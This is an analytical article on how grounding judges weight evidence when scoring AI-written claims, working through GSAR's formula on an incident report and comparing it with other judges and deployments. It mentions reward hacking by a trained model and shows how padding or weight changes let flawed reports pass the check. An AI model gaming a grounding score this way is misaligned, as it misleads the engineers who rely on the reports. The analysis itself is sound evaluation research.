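# Evidence weights in grounding judges: set by experts, learned from data, or calibrated for each deployment

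## What is a grounding judge, and why would it weight evidence?

A grounding judge is a model or program that checks whether the evidence available to an AI system supports what the system has written. Developers use such checks because large language models, the text-generating models behind chatbots and AI agents, sometimes write fluent statements with no basis in the material available to them, a failure usually called hallucination. Two common remedies are retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step gives the model relevant documents before it answers, and tools, which let the model query a database or a live computer system. Both provide evidence but don't ensure that the model relies on it.

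A grounding judge works claim by claim, a claim being a single statement that someone could check by itself. It usually produces a groundedness score, a number from 0 to 1 for how far the evidence supports the claims. Developers use this score to compare systems in testing, and in operation it can determine whether anyone sees an answer. Some judges also give each kind of evidence a weight, so that a claim resting on a measurement counts differently from one resting on a guess. People must choose these weights or a procedure must estimate them from data, and it is not obvious which people or which data to rely on.

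### One incident report, step by step

GSAR (Grounding-Stratified Adaptive Replanning) combines a judge with rules for acting on its verdict. It is for systems in which several AI agents investigate a fault in a computer service and then write a joint report. In *GSAR*, Kamelhar (2026), an architect at the software company Oracle, works through a report that makes five claims, roughly as follows: processor use on one machine reached 97% at 14:02; the rate of incoming requests dropped at the same moment; a runaway background job is the likely cause; a network problem across the region is also plausible; and the overload was brief.

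The judge first splits the report into claims. In this example, each sentence already makes a single claim, but a sentence in a real report may make several. "The processor hit 97% because of a runaway job" contains a measurement and a guess about its cause. A judge that gives the whole sentence one label must either accept the guess because the measurement is supported or reject the measurement because the guess is not.

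Next the judge matches each claim to evidence. Oracle's code notebook *GSAR Typed Grounding* includes a version of the same example. The evidence there is two rows from a metrics query, showing processor use of 97.2% and 12.4 requests per second, and an alert that fired one second earlier. The notebook treats both measurements as fully supported. But a single reading of 12.4 cannot show a drop, so even this easy match involves some judgement.

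The judge then labels each claim. The first two are supported. Nothing in the evidence points to a background job, so that claim is unsupported. A later log shows the overload continuing through 14:17, so the claim that it was brief is contradicted. The claim about a network problem gets GSAR's fourth label, "complementary", which means an alternative view that neither repeats nor conflicts with the supported claims. A judge without that label would probably mark the claim unsupported.

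A judge that penalizes contradicted claims but not unsupported ones can give high scores to answers with no grounding. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used DeepEval, an evaluation tool that lowers the faithfulness score only for claims that contradict the supplied documents. Answers written from retrieved documents scored between 0.893 and 0.902, while answers written without documents scored 0.978 because they had nothing to contradict.

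Finally, the judge combines the labels into a score. The simplest way is to divide the number of supported claims by the total, which gives 2 out of 5, or 0.4. GSAR's formula gives about 0.76 because it also credits the complementary claim, softens the penalty for the contradicted one and applies evidence weights. Only part of the difference comes from the weights. The system sends the report if the score is 0.80 or above, rewrites it from the same evidence if the score is between 0.65 and 0.80, and has the agents investigate again if it is below 0.65. This report is therefore rewritten, which should remove or soften the claims about the runaway job and the brief overload. A rewrite takes one more call to a language model, while Kamelhar estimates that a new investigation typically costs ten to a hundred times as much, so a difference of a few hundredths of a point around 0.65 can greatly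 increase the cost.

### Supported and true

A groundedness score measures how well the evidence at hand supports a claim, which can differ from whether the claim is true. *HHEM v2*, a blog post from Vectara, which sells RAG software, gives an example in which the source text mentions only a burger for lunch and the output adds that Apollo 11 put astronauts on the moon. The addition is true but unsupported by the source. A claim can also be grounded and false. If a faulty sensor logs 97% while the processor sits idle, a report of 97% matches the evidence but is wrong.

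Judges confuse the two standards when their instructions don't clearly separate them. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, had people label 900 answers to general-knowledge questions for factual errors, then had language models judge the same answers against short reference answers. With a prompt that asked for faithfulness to the reference, GPT-5.4 made 111 errors on one set of 300 answers, 110 of them false alarms. Many answers included details that the short reference did not contain. With a prompt that asked for factual correctness and explained that a detail missing from the reference does not contradict it, the model's agreement with the human labels on that set rose from 0.31 to 0.78, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Claude Opus 4.7's agreement changed little (0.71 to 0.76), apparently because it had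 applied the first prompt more loosely. Valjakka and colleagues do not treat faithfulness as the wrong standard, and it is often the intended one for RAG and summaries.

In incident work, AI agents often give correct answers without adequate support. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 754 staged faults in two cloud applications and recorded which diagnostic facts each agent had established. GPT-5 named the right cause without gathering all the evidence needed to confirm it in 33.1% of cases on one application and 29.4% on the other. An engineer reading such a report has poor grounds for believing the answer, even though it is correct. A judge that sees only the final text may not notice the missing evidence. In a case described in *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026), two language-model judges scored a plausible answer 0.85 or higher although the agent had never retrieved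 the document on which the answer depended.

### Judges that count all support alike

Ragas, a widely used open-source toolkit, uses the plain count of supported claims. In *Ragas*, Es, James and colleagues (2023) prompt a language model to break an answer into statements and to say yes or no on whether the retrieved text supports each one. They divide the number of yeses by the total and call the result faithfulness. In their own test, on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages, this method agreed with human annotators about which of two answers was more faithful 95% of the time, compared with 72% for asking ChatGPT to score answers from 0 to 10. The test was fairly easy, since ChatGPT had written one answer in each pair without seeing the page.

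The formula has not changed since. *Faithfulness*, in Ragas' current documentation, illustrates it with an answer that says Einstein was born in Germany on 20 March 1879, checked against a text that gives 14 March. The statement about the country passes and the one about the date fails, so the score is 0.5. Each statement that passes adds one to the count, regardless of which passage supports it.

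Vectara's HHEM (Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model) is a small classifier that takes the source material and the output as a pair of texts and returns one number between 0 and 1, without counting claims. In Vectara's *Hallucination Detection*, which compares two versions of the model, an output that scores 0.5 or below counts as hallucinated. Because all the evidence goes in as one block, no part of it can be given its own weight. The judge in Microsoft's *RetrievalGroundedness judge* returns a yes or no with an explanation. It accepts either retrieved documents or tool output as context and does not distinguish between them.

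Kamelhar objects that under such methods a claim backed by a tool-verified value and a claim backed by general domain knowledge contribute the same amount. This is slightly imprecise for Ragas, where a claim that rests only on general knowledge should fail the check because the retrieved text does not contain it. The objection does hold for differences within the retrieved text, since a claim gets the same single point whether its support is a log line, a wiki page or a colleague's hunch pasted into an incident channel.

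These judges are still in use, and their labels are noisy even before weighting. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) rescored 9,226 cited claims with an open version of HHEM and found that it agreed with the study's main judge on 74.9% of support decisions. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), Ragas scored all 20 hand-labelled responses below 1, including five that the author considered free of unsupported claims. Evidence weights change how much such labels count but cannot correct wrong ones.

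### Why a reading and a guess might count differently

Oracle's documentation page *GSAR* describes an agent that collects three real log lines, two real metric points and a real alert, then concludes that a configuration change caused an outage. The evidence shows only that the change came thirty seconds before the outage. According to Oracle, a single score for the whole answer often misses this error because the facts are correct and only the conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Kamelhar is concerned that whoever acts on the report, whether an on-call engineer or an automatic repair program, cannot tell what the agents measured from what they inferred unless the judge separates the two.

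GSAR keeps them apart by giving every claim an evidence type, the kind of support on which it rests. "A row in the metrics table" is one type and "the model's own inference" is another. Each type has an evidence weight, the number that says how much claims of that type count in the score. Oracle lists these defaults:

| What the claim rests on | Default weight |
|---|---|
| A row of tool output | 1.00 |
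| A specific field in the output of an agent's step | 0.95 |
| The alert or signal that started the investigation | 0.90 |
| A separate finding that offers another perspective | 0.85 |
| A combination of findings from several agents | 0.80 |
| The absence of a signal | 0.70 |
| The model's own inference | 0.60 |
| Textbook knowledge or a runbook (a team's written operating procedures) | 0.60 |

The language model assigns the labels and types, and ordinary code applies the weights, so a team can adjust the weights without changing the model. But the model can assign the wrong type. Kamelhar reports that judges in production tend to classify claims drawn from an alert as inference when the alert's origin is unclear.

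One reason to rank evidence this way is reliability, meaning how often a source is correct. If a sensor's readings are correct 99% of the time, a designer may reasonably want claims based on them to count for more than a model's guesses. Weights based on reliability take some account of truth, which a plain groundedness score leaves out.

Authority is the standing that an organisation gives a source, and it may rest on rules or responsibility as well as on reliability. A runbook may be the official rule on who can restart a database even if half its pages are out of date. The table above gives the runbook the same weight as the model's own inference. That weight might seem too low to a team whose auditors expect it to follow the runbook, and too high to a team that hasn't opened its runbook in two years.

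Each of those teams has its own deployment, an installation of a system with its own users, sources, rules and consequences of error. The same incident agent installed at a bank and at a games studio counts as two deployments. Scores can change a good deal depending on what each deployment accepts as evidence. *NEIGHBOR* (2026), a study of an AI agent that answers residents' questions about community services, had a human expert and a language-model judge mark the same 350 answers on the same dimensions. The expert accepted details missing from the reference answer, such as an office's opening hours, as long as they did not contradict it. The judge's rubric counted such details as fabrications. For the four versions of the agent that used tools, the judge's average marks were between 0.99 and 1.95 points below the expert's, which the study attributes to this difference in rules.

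Calibration means adjusting a judge to match examples that people have already labelled with the right answers. Vectara calibrated HHEM v2 on human-labelled summaries from two public benchmarks, so that a score of 0.8 would mean an 80% chance that the output is consistent with its source. Per-deployment calibration uses a graded set, which is a sample of outputs from that deployment scored by graders whom the people running it trust. It may change the weights, the thresholds or the scale of the score.

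### Kamelhar's statement of the problem

In the limitations of the GSAR paper, Kamelhar calls the weights "an expert prior," meaning a starting estimate based on someone's knowledge of the field, before any fitting to data. Kamelhar writes that learning them from a large collection of human-graded reports would be a natural next step, but that the same claim can deserve different weights in different deployments, depending on what counts as authoritative in each. Because a single set of learned weights may therefore overfit to one deployment, Kamelhar calls per-deployment calibration "the more honest choice."

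The paper makes this argument in only three sentences and does not test it. Its experiments all use FEVER, a public collection of statements to check against Wikipedia. They compare the default weights with equal weights but not with learned ones, and they don't include a second deployment. One exercise compares GSAR's scores with those of an independent grader, but that grader is another language model, and Kamelhar does not refit the weights to its scores.

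The word "overfit" also covers two different problems. In statistics it normally means fitting quirks of the training data that do not recur elsewhere. If the graded reports all come from one bank, whose graders treat the runbook as final, the learned weights will reflect that bank's convention as if it were a fact about runbooks. If the reports come from fifty organisations, the likelier result is an average that suits none of them especially well, a milder and perhaps tolerable fault. Kamelhar's preferred remedy assumes that a small local graded set can determine eight weights and two thresholds well enough to beat the defaults, but Kamelhar reports no attempt to do this.

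## What do the weights do to the score?

In GSAR's formula, a weight of 0.60 for inference makes a claim resting on the model's own reasoning affect the score less than a claim resting on a reading, whether or not the claim is supported. A supported inference raises the score less, and an unsupported one lowers it less. In some reports, lowering the weight therefore raises the score.

### The formula

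In GSAR's notation, G is the set of supported ("grounded") claims, U the unsupported ones, X the contradicted ones and K the complementary ones. W(G) is the sum of the evidence weights of the claims in G, and W(U), W(X) and W(K) are the same sums for the other groups. Kamelhar defines the score S as

S = (W(G) + W(K)) / (W(G) + W(U) + ρ·W(X) + W(K))

The parameter ρ (rho) is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the penalty for a contradicted claim, and its default is 0.5. The default weights are those listed earlier, and the thresholds are 0.80 for sending a report and 0.65 for rewriting it. If the denominator is zero, for instance because there are no claims, S is 0.5 by convention.

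The five-claim incident report works out as follows:

| Claim | Label | Evidence type | Weight | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor use reached 97% | Supported | Row of tool output | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The request rate dropped | Supported | Specific field | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| A runaway job is the likely cause | Unsupported | Inference | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| A network problem is also plausible | Complementary | Alternative perspective | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
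| The overload was brief | Contradicted | Inference | 0.60 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Total | | | | 2.80 | 3.70 |

The score is 2.80 / 3.70 = 0.757, which leads to a rewrite. A plain count gives 0.4. Crediting the complementary claim raises that to 0.6, halving the penalty for the contradicted claim raises it to 0.667, and the evidence weights add the remaining 0.09.

Oddly, a report can score higher when evidence contradicts one of its claims than when the claim is merely unsupported. If the later log, which shows the overload continuing, did not exist, the claim that the overload was brief would be unsupported. Its full 0.60 would go into the denominator, and the score would be 0.70. With the log, which disproves the claim, the score rises to 0.757. Because ρ cannot exceed 1, a contradicted claim never lowers the score more than an unsupported claim of the same type. Kamelhar's stated purpose for ρ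 is only to keep contradicted claims in the denominator, which any positive value does, so that a report cannot score as if it had never made them.

### A weighted average of support rates

Kamelhar does not rearrange the formula, but doing so makes its behaviour easier to see. Take one evidence type with weight w. Let m be the number of claims of that type in the report, counting each contradicted claim as ρ of a claim. Let p be the type's support rate, meaning the share of m that is supported or complementary. Then, summing over types,

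S = sum of (w·m·p) / sum of (w·m)

So S is a weighted average of the support rates. In the incident report, inference has m = 1.5 and p = 0, while the three other types present each have m = 1 and p = 1.

Only the ratios between weights affect the score, so halving all eight weights leaves every score unchanged. A weight of 0.60 for inferences therefore means only that an inference counts 0.6 times as much as a row of tool output, not that inferences are right 60% of the time. If all the claims in a report are of the same type, the weight cancels out.

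A fully supported report also scores 1 under any positive weights, since every support rate in the average is 1. Four supported inferences therefore score the same as four supported readings. This conflicts with the main text of the GSAR paper, where Kamelhar writes that replacing a supported reading with a supported inference strictly lowers the score. The proof in the appendix adds the condition that the report must also contain an unsupported or contradicted claim.

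People who set weights for an average often misjudge how the weights will affect the result. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, studied indices such as the Human Development Index, which combine several measures of a country into one number. Experts usually choose the weights to express importance, but the ratio of two weights is a rate of exchange. In GSAR, the ratio of 1.00 to 0.60 means that five unsupported inferences add as much to the denominator as three unsupported readings.

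A claim type's actual influence on the score also depends on how many claims of that type a report contains and how much their support rate varies between reports. In a report with one reading and ten inferences, the inferences make up 6/7 of the average despite their low weight. Paruolo and colleagues give the example of a dean who averages three measures of staff performance with equal weights. If the publication scores have seven times the variance of each of the other two measures and all three are uncorrelated, publications account for 78% of the variation in the result. Something similar probably happens in incident reports, because an agent that copies readings correctly nearly every time will have a support rate near 1 for readings in every report, and most of the differences between scores will come from the inferences.

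### When a lower weight raises the score

Let D be the denominator of S. Differentiating S with respect to the weight of one type gives

dS/dw = m·(p − S) / D

Since m and D are positive, lowering a type's weight raises S if the type's support rate is below the score of the whole report, and reduces S if the rate is above it.

For the inference weight in the incident report, the derivative is 1.5 × (0 − 0.757) / 3.70, or about −0.31, so cutting the weight by 0.1 adds roughly 0.03 to the score. Cutting it from 0.60 to 0.20 raises the score to 2.80 / 3.10 = 0.903, and the system sends the report unchanged, as it does at any inference weight below about 0.47. At a weight of 0 the score is 1.0, although one inference has no support and a log contradicts the other.

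Kamelhar recommends this same adjustment to cautious users, saying that deployments with strict regulatory requirements can push the weights for inference and domain knowledge towards 0 "to force tool-observed grounding before any downstream action is taken." In the incident report, the adjustment has the opposite effect because it removes the two bad claims from the check.

The advice does work for some reports. Suppose a report makes three supported inferences and one claim about a tool reading that no tool output supports. With the default weights, it scores 1.80 / 2.80 = 0.643. Cutting the inference weight to 0.20 lowers the score to 0.60 / 1.60 = 0.375, and cutting it to 0 lowers the score to 0. The score falls because the supported inferences do less to offset the invented reading.

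Reports like the first one are probably more common. Oracle's documentation of Kamelhar's method defines the inference type as inference internal to the model, with no tool support. A judge that follows this definition will put most unfounded guesses in that category, so the category's support rate will tend to be below the report's average. A deployment that lowers the category's weight to be stricter will then usually get a more lenient judge.

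If inferences have a weight of exactly 0, a report made up entirely of inferences has a denominator of zero and scores 0.5 by convention, which triggers a new investigation. That is presumably the right result for a strict deployment. But adding one supported reading raises the score from 0.5 to 1.0, and the system sends the report with all its inferences.

Padding also works at the default weights. If the incident report included one more correct reading, such as processor use at 14:03, it would score 3.80 / 4.70 = 0.809 and go out with both bad claims still in it. With equal weights, it would need three extra readings to reach 0.80. The default weights make padding easier because they give the most weight to readings, which are easy to state correctly. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found a similar weakness in VeriScore, a tool that checks claims against web search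 results: it credits supported claims even when they are irrelevant or repeated. The training method FactGRPO also rewarded such claims, which allowed a model to earn a higher reward without giving better answers, a problem known as reward hacking.

Raising the thresholds is a safer way to be strict, because it cannot make a report easier to send. Oracle's notebook includes a strict profile with thresholds of 0.95 and 0.85. Under that profile, the incident report's score of 0.757 leads to a new investigation.

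### Trust and importance

The trouble arises because a weight can represent either trust, which is how much credit a claim should get for having this kind of support, or importance, which is how much it matters whether the claim has support at all. Kamelhar describes the weights as "epistemic strength", which is trust, but puts them in both the numerator and the denominator, where they act as importance.

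A trust weight belongs only in the numerator. One simple version keeps GSAR's numerator and divides it by the number of claims:

| Report | Inference weight | GSAR score | Same numerator divided by number of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report (five claims) | 0.60 | 0.757 | 0.56 |
| | 0.20 | 0.903 | 0.56 |
| | 0 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Three supported inferences, one unsupported reading | 0.60 | 0.643 | 0.45 |
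| | 0.20 | 0.375 | 0.15 |
| | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four supported inferences | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| | 0 | 0.50 (by convention) | 0 |

Dividing by the unweighted number of claims ensures that lowering a weight can never raise the score. Ragas already divides this way. So does a simpler evaluator in the same Oracle toolkit as GSAR, which averages the scores of individual claims, according to Oracle's *Reasoning*, a documentation page that includes the source code. A team could multiply those scores by trust weights without changing anything else.

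Under this alternative, the absolute size of each weight matters, so a report containing only supported inferences can never score above 0.60, and the thresholds would need to change. A supported claim can also lower the score. Three supported readings score 1.00, but adding a well-supported diagnosis reduces that to 0.90. The diagnosis is usually the reason for writing the report, yet a system that rewrites reports to improve their scores could raise this one by deleting it. GSAR's formula avoids this problem because adding a supported claim never reduces S.

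Another design, proposed in *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), adds up trust without counting the claims. Its score, called Provenance Density, starts by adding up the reputations of the web pages that match each claim: 1.0 for sites such as Wikipedia, government pages and major news outlets, 0.1 for sites such as Reddit, and 0.5 for everything else. Each reputation is first multiplied by the cube of the share of the claim's keywords found on the page, so that weak matches count for little. The method then raises each claim's sum to the power 1.2, adds up the results and scales the total to between 0 and 1. Unsupported claims neither raise nor lower the score, so ten claims that each match one top-rated page perfectly are enough for about 0.96, however many unsupported claims accompany them.

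Zhang and colleagues tested this evidence score on 200 model answers, 41 of which another language model had labelled as hallucinations. It ranked a sound answer above a hallucinated one 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance, so putting trust weights in the right part of a formula evidently doesn't guarantee a useful score. They suggest that popular misconceptions partly explain the poor result, since many pages repeat them. The full method also reduces the score when a model contradicts itself across repeated answers, and that check alone reached 60%.

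Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical framework for combining uncertain evidence, handles distrust in a third way. Kamelhar calls GSAR a simplification of it. *Analysis and Extension of the Evidential Reasoning Algorithm* (2019) explains that the theory's standard method multiplies a source's support by its reliability and assigns the remainder to "don't know". If a source fully backs a claim and has a reliability of 0.6, the claim gets 0.6 and the other 0.4 stays uncommitted. GSAR has no uncommitted share. When a claim is supported, a lower weight takes the same amount from the numerator and the denominator, so the score leaves out the doubt about that claim.

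GSAR's algebra suits weights meant as importance. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, use it to measure whether an answer covers the facts it should. A language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for how central it is to the topic. The score is the total importance of the covered facts divided by the total importance of all the facts. A fact of no importance correctly drops out of both totals.

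Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, weight an answer's claims by importance. They had a language model answer 6,733 questions and then alter each answer so that its key fact was wrong. For questions with a single right answer, the unweighted share of supported claims fell only from 82.6% to 76.6%, while the share among claims that a language model had labelled vital fell from 72.8% to 48.7%. Counting only vital claims amounts to giving them a weight of 1 and all others 0.

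They also tried a fixed rule that flags an answer if any vital claim is unsupported. It flagged 89.5% of the altered answers to these questions, but also 45.0% of the originals. Some of the originals must contain real errors, so the false alarm rate is lower, but a deployment that replaced its weights with such a rule could still hold back many acceptable reports. Wanner and colleagues leave open where graded importance weights should come from. They expect the weights would have to match users' preferences and might depend on the type of question.

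In the incident report, the claim about the runaway job is the least trustworthy kind of claim, and GSAR gives it the lowest weight in the table. It is also the claim that matters most to an engineer who is about to kill the job. If its weight were 2.0 to reflect its importance and the others stayed the same, the score would be 2.80 / 5.10 = 0.549, and the agents would investigate again. A single number per type cannot express both trust and importance. A formula could use two, multiplying each supported claim's importance by the trust in its evidence, adding the results, and dividing by the total importance of all claims, but someone would then have to set twice as many numbers.

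### What happened when Kamelhar made the weights equal

In an ablation test on statements from FEVER, Kamelhar replaced the default weights with equal ones to see what changed. The judges were GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus.

When the judges checked one FEVER statement at a time, the weights made almost no difference. On 50 statements with GPT-5.4 and 200 with Opus, the weights did not change the mean score or the numbers of reports sent, rewritten and reinvestigated, to the precision reported. On 1,000 statements per judge, equal weights lowered the mean by between 0.003 and 0.005. This is because, with a single claim, S is either w/w = 1 or 0/w = 0, whatever the weight. The small remaining effect presumably comes from statements that the judge split into several claims.

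The same arithmetic casts doubt on a result about ρ. Setting ρ to 0 raised the mean score on single statements by 0.058 for three of the judges and by 0.045 for GPT-5.4. Kamelhar treats this consistency as strong evidence for the contradiction penalty, but most of the rise probably comes from the convention for a zero denominator. A lone contradicted claim scores 0 at any positive ρ. When ρ is 0, the denominator is also 0, and the convention sets the score to 0.5.

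Kamelhar next had a model write summaries of three to five sentences from the retrieved evidence. Their mean scores were about 0.96 to 0.99, and again, changing the weights had no visible effect. A fully supported summary scores 1 under any positive weights, so the weights could change these scores very little.

The weights mattered only when Kamelhar told the model to overreach in its summaries. Each summary had to include at least one directly supported claim, one plausible inference without direct support and one confident claim that went beyond the evidence. On 200 summaries per judge, equal weights lowered the mean score by 0.04 with GPT-5.4 (from 0.83), by 0.05 with Gemini (from 0.69) and by 0.08 with both Sonnet (from 0.65) and Opus (from 0.60). Runs with 1,000 summaries, which left out Gemini, gave nearly the same differences.

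This is the pattern to expect if the unsupported claims were mostly inferences. Equal weights make inferences count for more relative to readings, so the score falls if the support rate for inferences is below S. The five-claim incident report's score falls in the same way, from 0.757 to 0.667.

Equal weights lowered the mean score by 0.08, but this doesn't show which weights are better. Kamelhar says that equal weights "hurt" the mean and counts this in favour of evidence weights. However, all of these summaries were supposed to contain an overreach, and a separate language-model grader gave a sample of them an average of only 1.5 out of 5. The default weights therefore gave higher scores to bad summaries, which doesn't count in their favour. The lower mean isn't evidence for equal weights either, because subtracting 0.08 from every score would lower the mean just as much without helping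 the judge tell good summaries from bad ones.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* shows how much a score can change while the answers stay the same. The paper rechecked claims from model-written biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results. For methods that produce long responses, the share of supported claims fell by about twenty points, and the ranking of the methods changed.

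Testing the weights means comparing how well each set separates good reports from bad, which requires trusted grades for those reports. Kamelhar proposes such a test in the evaluation plan and predicts that equal weights would weaken the correlation between S and human grades. The published experiments do not include this test.

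## Why might the same claim deserve different weights in two deployments?

Trusted grades from one deployment can show which weights work there, but graders in another deployment may rightly want different ones. Kamelhar attributes this to what each deployment treats as authoritative, but "authoritative" covers several differences. A source may be more reliable in one place than in another, a rule may bind one organisation but not another, and a source may have a stake in some questions but not in others. Deployments also differ in how much harm their mistakes do. These differences call for different adjustments, often to something other than the evidence weight.

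### Reliability

Many clinics keep a problem list, a summary of known conditions, for each patient. *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention* describes earlier fieldwork in which the researchers observed and interviewed 63 clinicians. In many practices, clinicians frustrated by gaps in the lists had stopped updating them. The lists then got worse, and colleagues gave up on them too.

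Suppose an AI assistant writes that a patient does not have diabetes because the patient's list of conditions doesn't mention it. At each of two clinics, 10% of patients have diabetes, and neither clinic records it for patients who don't have it. If the first clinic records 95% of its cases, the chance that an unlisted patient has diabetes is 0.005 / 0.905, or about 0.6%. If the second records only 50%, the chance is 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5.3%. The same claim is nearly ten times as likely to be wrong at the second clinic, but GSAR's default weight for the absence of a signal would be 0.70 at both.

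This difference affects whether the claim is true, so it belongs in the evidence weight. Rewording the claim as "the list does not mention diabetes" would make it accurate at both clinics, but it would no longer tell the doctor whether the patient has diabetes. A higher threshold at the second clinic would make the judge stricter about every claim, including those based on laboratory results, which may be as reliable there as at the first clinic.

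### Rules

Some sources matter because people have to follow them. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives the example of the UK Supreme Court, whose precedents can bind the High Court, while the High Court's cannot bind it. This kind of authority depends on both courts, so a single number attached to a judgment can't capture it.

Systems often give each source a single score, regardless of who is asking. *Legal-R1* (2026), which describes an AI agent for legal questions, ranks precedents from a collection of Chinese cases partly by the level of the court. The 195 cases in the top tier get an authority score of 1.1, the next 3,731 get 1.05 and the remaining 49,351 get 1.0. These scores may be a fair approximation for users in China, but they would be useless to a lawyer in Germany. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) scores websites by PageRank,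 a measure based on links between pages, which also does not depend on who is asking.

Medicine has similar differences. Under US guidelines, a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a 4.5% risk of heart disease or stroke over the next ten years should start a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug. Under guidance from NICE, which issues clinical guidelines in England, doctors would not routinely offer her one, because her risk is below 10%. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) built 731 pairs of such cases from the US and international editions of a clinical reference work.

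Seven Gemini models received the patient's details and the region, but no guideline. On average, their plans followed the US recommendations 11.1 percentage points more often than the international ones. Some answers used British terms, such as the emergency number 999, but applied criteria more typical of the US. Supplying the right region's guideline roughly halved the gap, to 5.4 points, and supplying the wrong one sharply reduced adherence in both regions. So a difference in rules can also produce a difference in reliability. A model's general medical knowledge is a better guide to local practice in Boston than in London, so GSAR's weight of 0.60 for textbook knowledge may be too high in London.

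The rules themselves concern obligation, and the claim should name them. "This patient should take a statin" leaves out whose guidance applies, while "US guidelines recommend a statin for this patient" includes it and has the same support in both cities. Similarly, a company's refund page can show what the company has promised its customers, but not that 30 days is a reasonable time to return a faulty laptop.

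### Transplant handbooks

Li, Padman and Krishnan (2026), in *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer*, measured how often local guidance differs within one field and one country. Their collection, TransplantQA, combines 102 patient handbooks from 23 US transplant centres, covering heart, lung, kidney, liver and pancreas transplants, with 1,115 questions from patient forums, medical organisations and hospital websites. They looked for answers to 311 general questions in every handbook, and to the other 804 only in handbooks for the matching organ.

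The retrieval method, HERO-QA, passes the whole handbook to the language model if the handbook has at most 80,000 characters. For a longer handbook, it runs four searches in parallel over headings, sections and short passages, merges and reranks the results, and passes on the best passages with the sections around them. The model, Qwen3-32B, must answer from that text alone or reply that the handbook does not address the question. The same model then compares the answers in pairs and gives each pair one of five labels.

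The original paper reported 5.73 million pairs. *Auditing Institutional Heterogeneity for Generative AI in Patient Education* (Li, Padman and Krishnan, 2026) later reported 1,772,261, counting each pair once even where an interrupted run had resumed. The table uses the later figures.

| Label | Meaning | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | At least one handbook has no answer | One centre covers diet and the other does not | 1,615,385 |
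| Consistent | Same recommendation | Both warn against grapefruit, which interacts with the anti-rejection drug tacrolimus | 35,910 |
| Complementary | Compatible, but different in detail | One lists side effects and the other also explains how to manage them | 89,822 |
| Divergent | A difference that matters clinically | Exercise from 6 weeks after the transplant, or from 8 to 12 weeks | 31,057 |
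| Contradictory | Directly opposed | One centre accepts living donors with an incompatible blood group and the other refuses them | 87 |

Among the 156,876 pairs with two answers, 19.8% diverged and 0.06% contradicted each other. *When Documents Disagree* (2026), an earlier study of transplant handbooks, found that 20.8% of 68,019 such pairs diverged. Divergence was most common on monitoring and daily life, which the study links to a lack of standard national guidelines.

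One pair in five is a rough figure, because "divergent" pairs are hard to tell from "complementary" ones. Two people labelled 200 of the pairs and agreed on 146. The model matched them on 87.7% of those, and most of its errors involved pairs that the people had called complementary. When Li and colleagues asked the model for a label first and the details afterwards, it kept only 4 of 40 divergent labels and changed 31 to complementary. Some real differences have good medical reasons, since a lung patient needs different tests from a heart patient, and some apparent differences may be search errors.

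Even so, in the exercise example, a grounding judge would find the claim "you can start exercising six weeks after your transplant" grounded at one centre and in conflict with the handbook at another. Giving each centre's handbook a high weight at that centre would produce the right verdicts, but it would hide whether the claim is about local instructions or medical safety. The local handbook is excellent evidence that the centre advises waiting six weeks, but any one handbook is fairly weak evidence that exercise is safe after six weeks, even at the centre that wrote it.

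### Costs

A wrong incident report might waste an hour at a games studio and stop payments at a bank. Suppose that sending an unsound report costs C, holding back a sound one costs H, and the report has a probability p of being sound. Sending it has an expected cost of (1 − p)·C, while holding it back has an expected cost of p·H. Sending is therefore cheaper when

p > C / (C + H)

If the two mistakes do the studio equal harm, it should send any report with p above 0.5. If an unsound report does the bank 19 times as much harm as a delay, its threshold should be 0.95. Both have the same reason to believe the report, so p is the same and only the threshold differs. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, offers a grounding check that blocks answers scoring below a chosen threshold, and it similarly advises that a customer-facing finance application may need a high one.

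GSAR's score is not a probability, so a team cannot simply put its costs into this formula. Changing the weights also changes the scores, so a threshold chosen under one set of weights may be wrong under another. Kamelhar therefore recommends calibrating the weights and threshold together for each deployment.

A single threshold also fails when errors in some claims do much more harm than errors in others. A report with ten equally weighted claims, nine of them supported, scores 0.9 whether the unsupported claim is "the overload was brief" or "no customer data left the network". The bank may be willing to send the report in the first case but not in the second, and no threshold on the total score can separate the two. The bank needs either a separate threshold for claims about customer data or a weight for importance alongside the one for trust.

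### Interest in the answer

The company that makes a password manager is probably the best source on how to reset a password in it, but a poor source on whether it is the best on the market, because the company would probably call it excellent whether or not that were true. How likely a source's claim is to be true therefore depends on the question as well as the source.

Zhou, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, propose a score for this that belongs to a page and a search query together, never to a publisher. A reviewer rates four things from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25: the page's material interest in the query (I), how strongly it argues for one side (A), how poorly it discloses the interest (O), and how independent it appears (P). The score is

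(I · A · O · P)^(1/4)

Suppose a review site earns commission from one password manager. For the query "which password manager is best?", a reviewer might rate the site 1 for interest and 0.75 for each of the other factors, which gives a score of 0.81. For a query about resetting a password, the interest rating might be 0, which makes the score 0 too.

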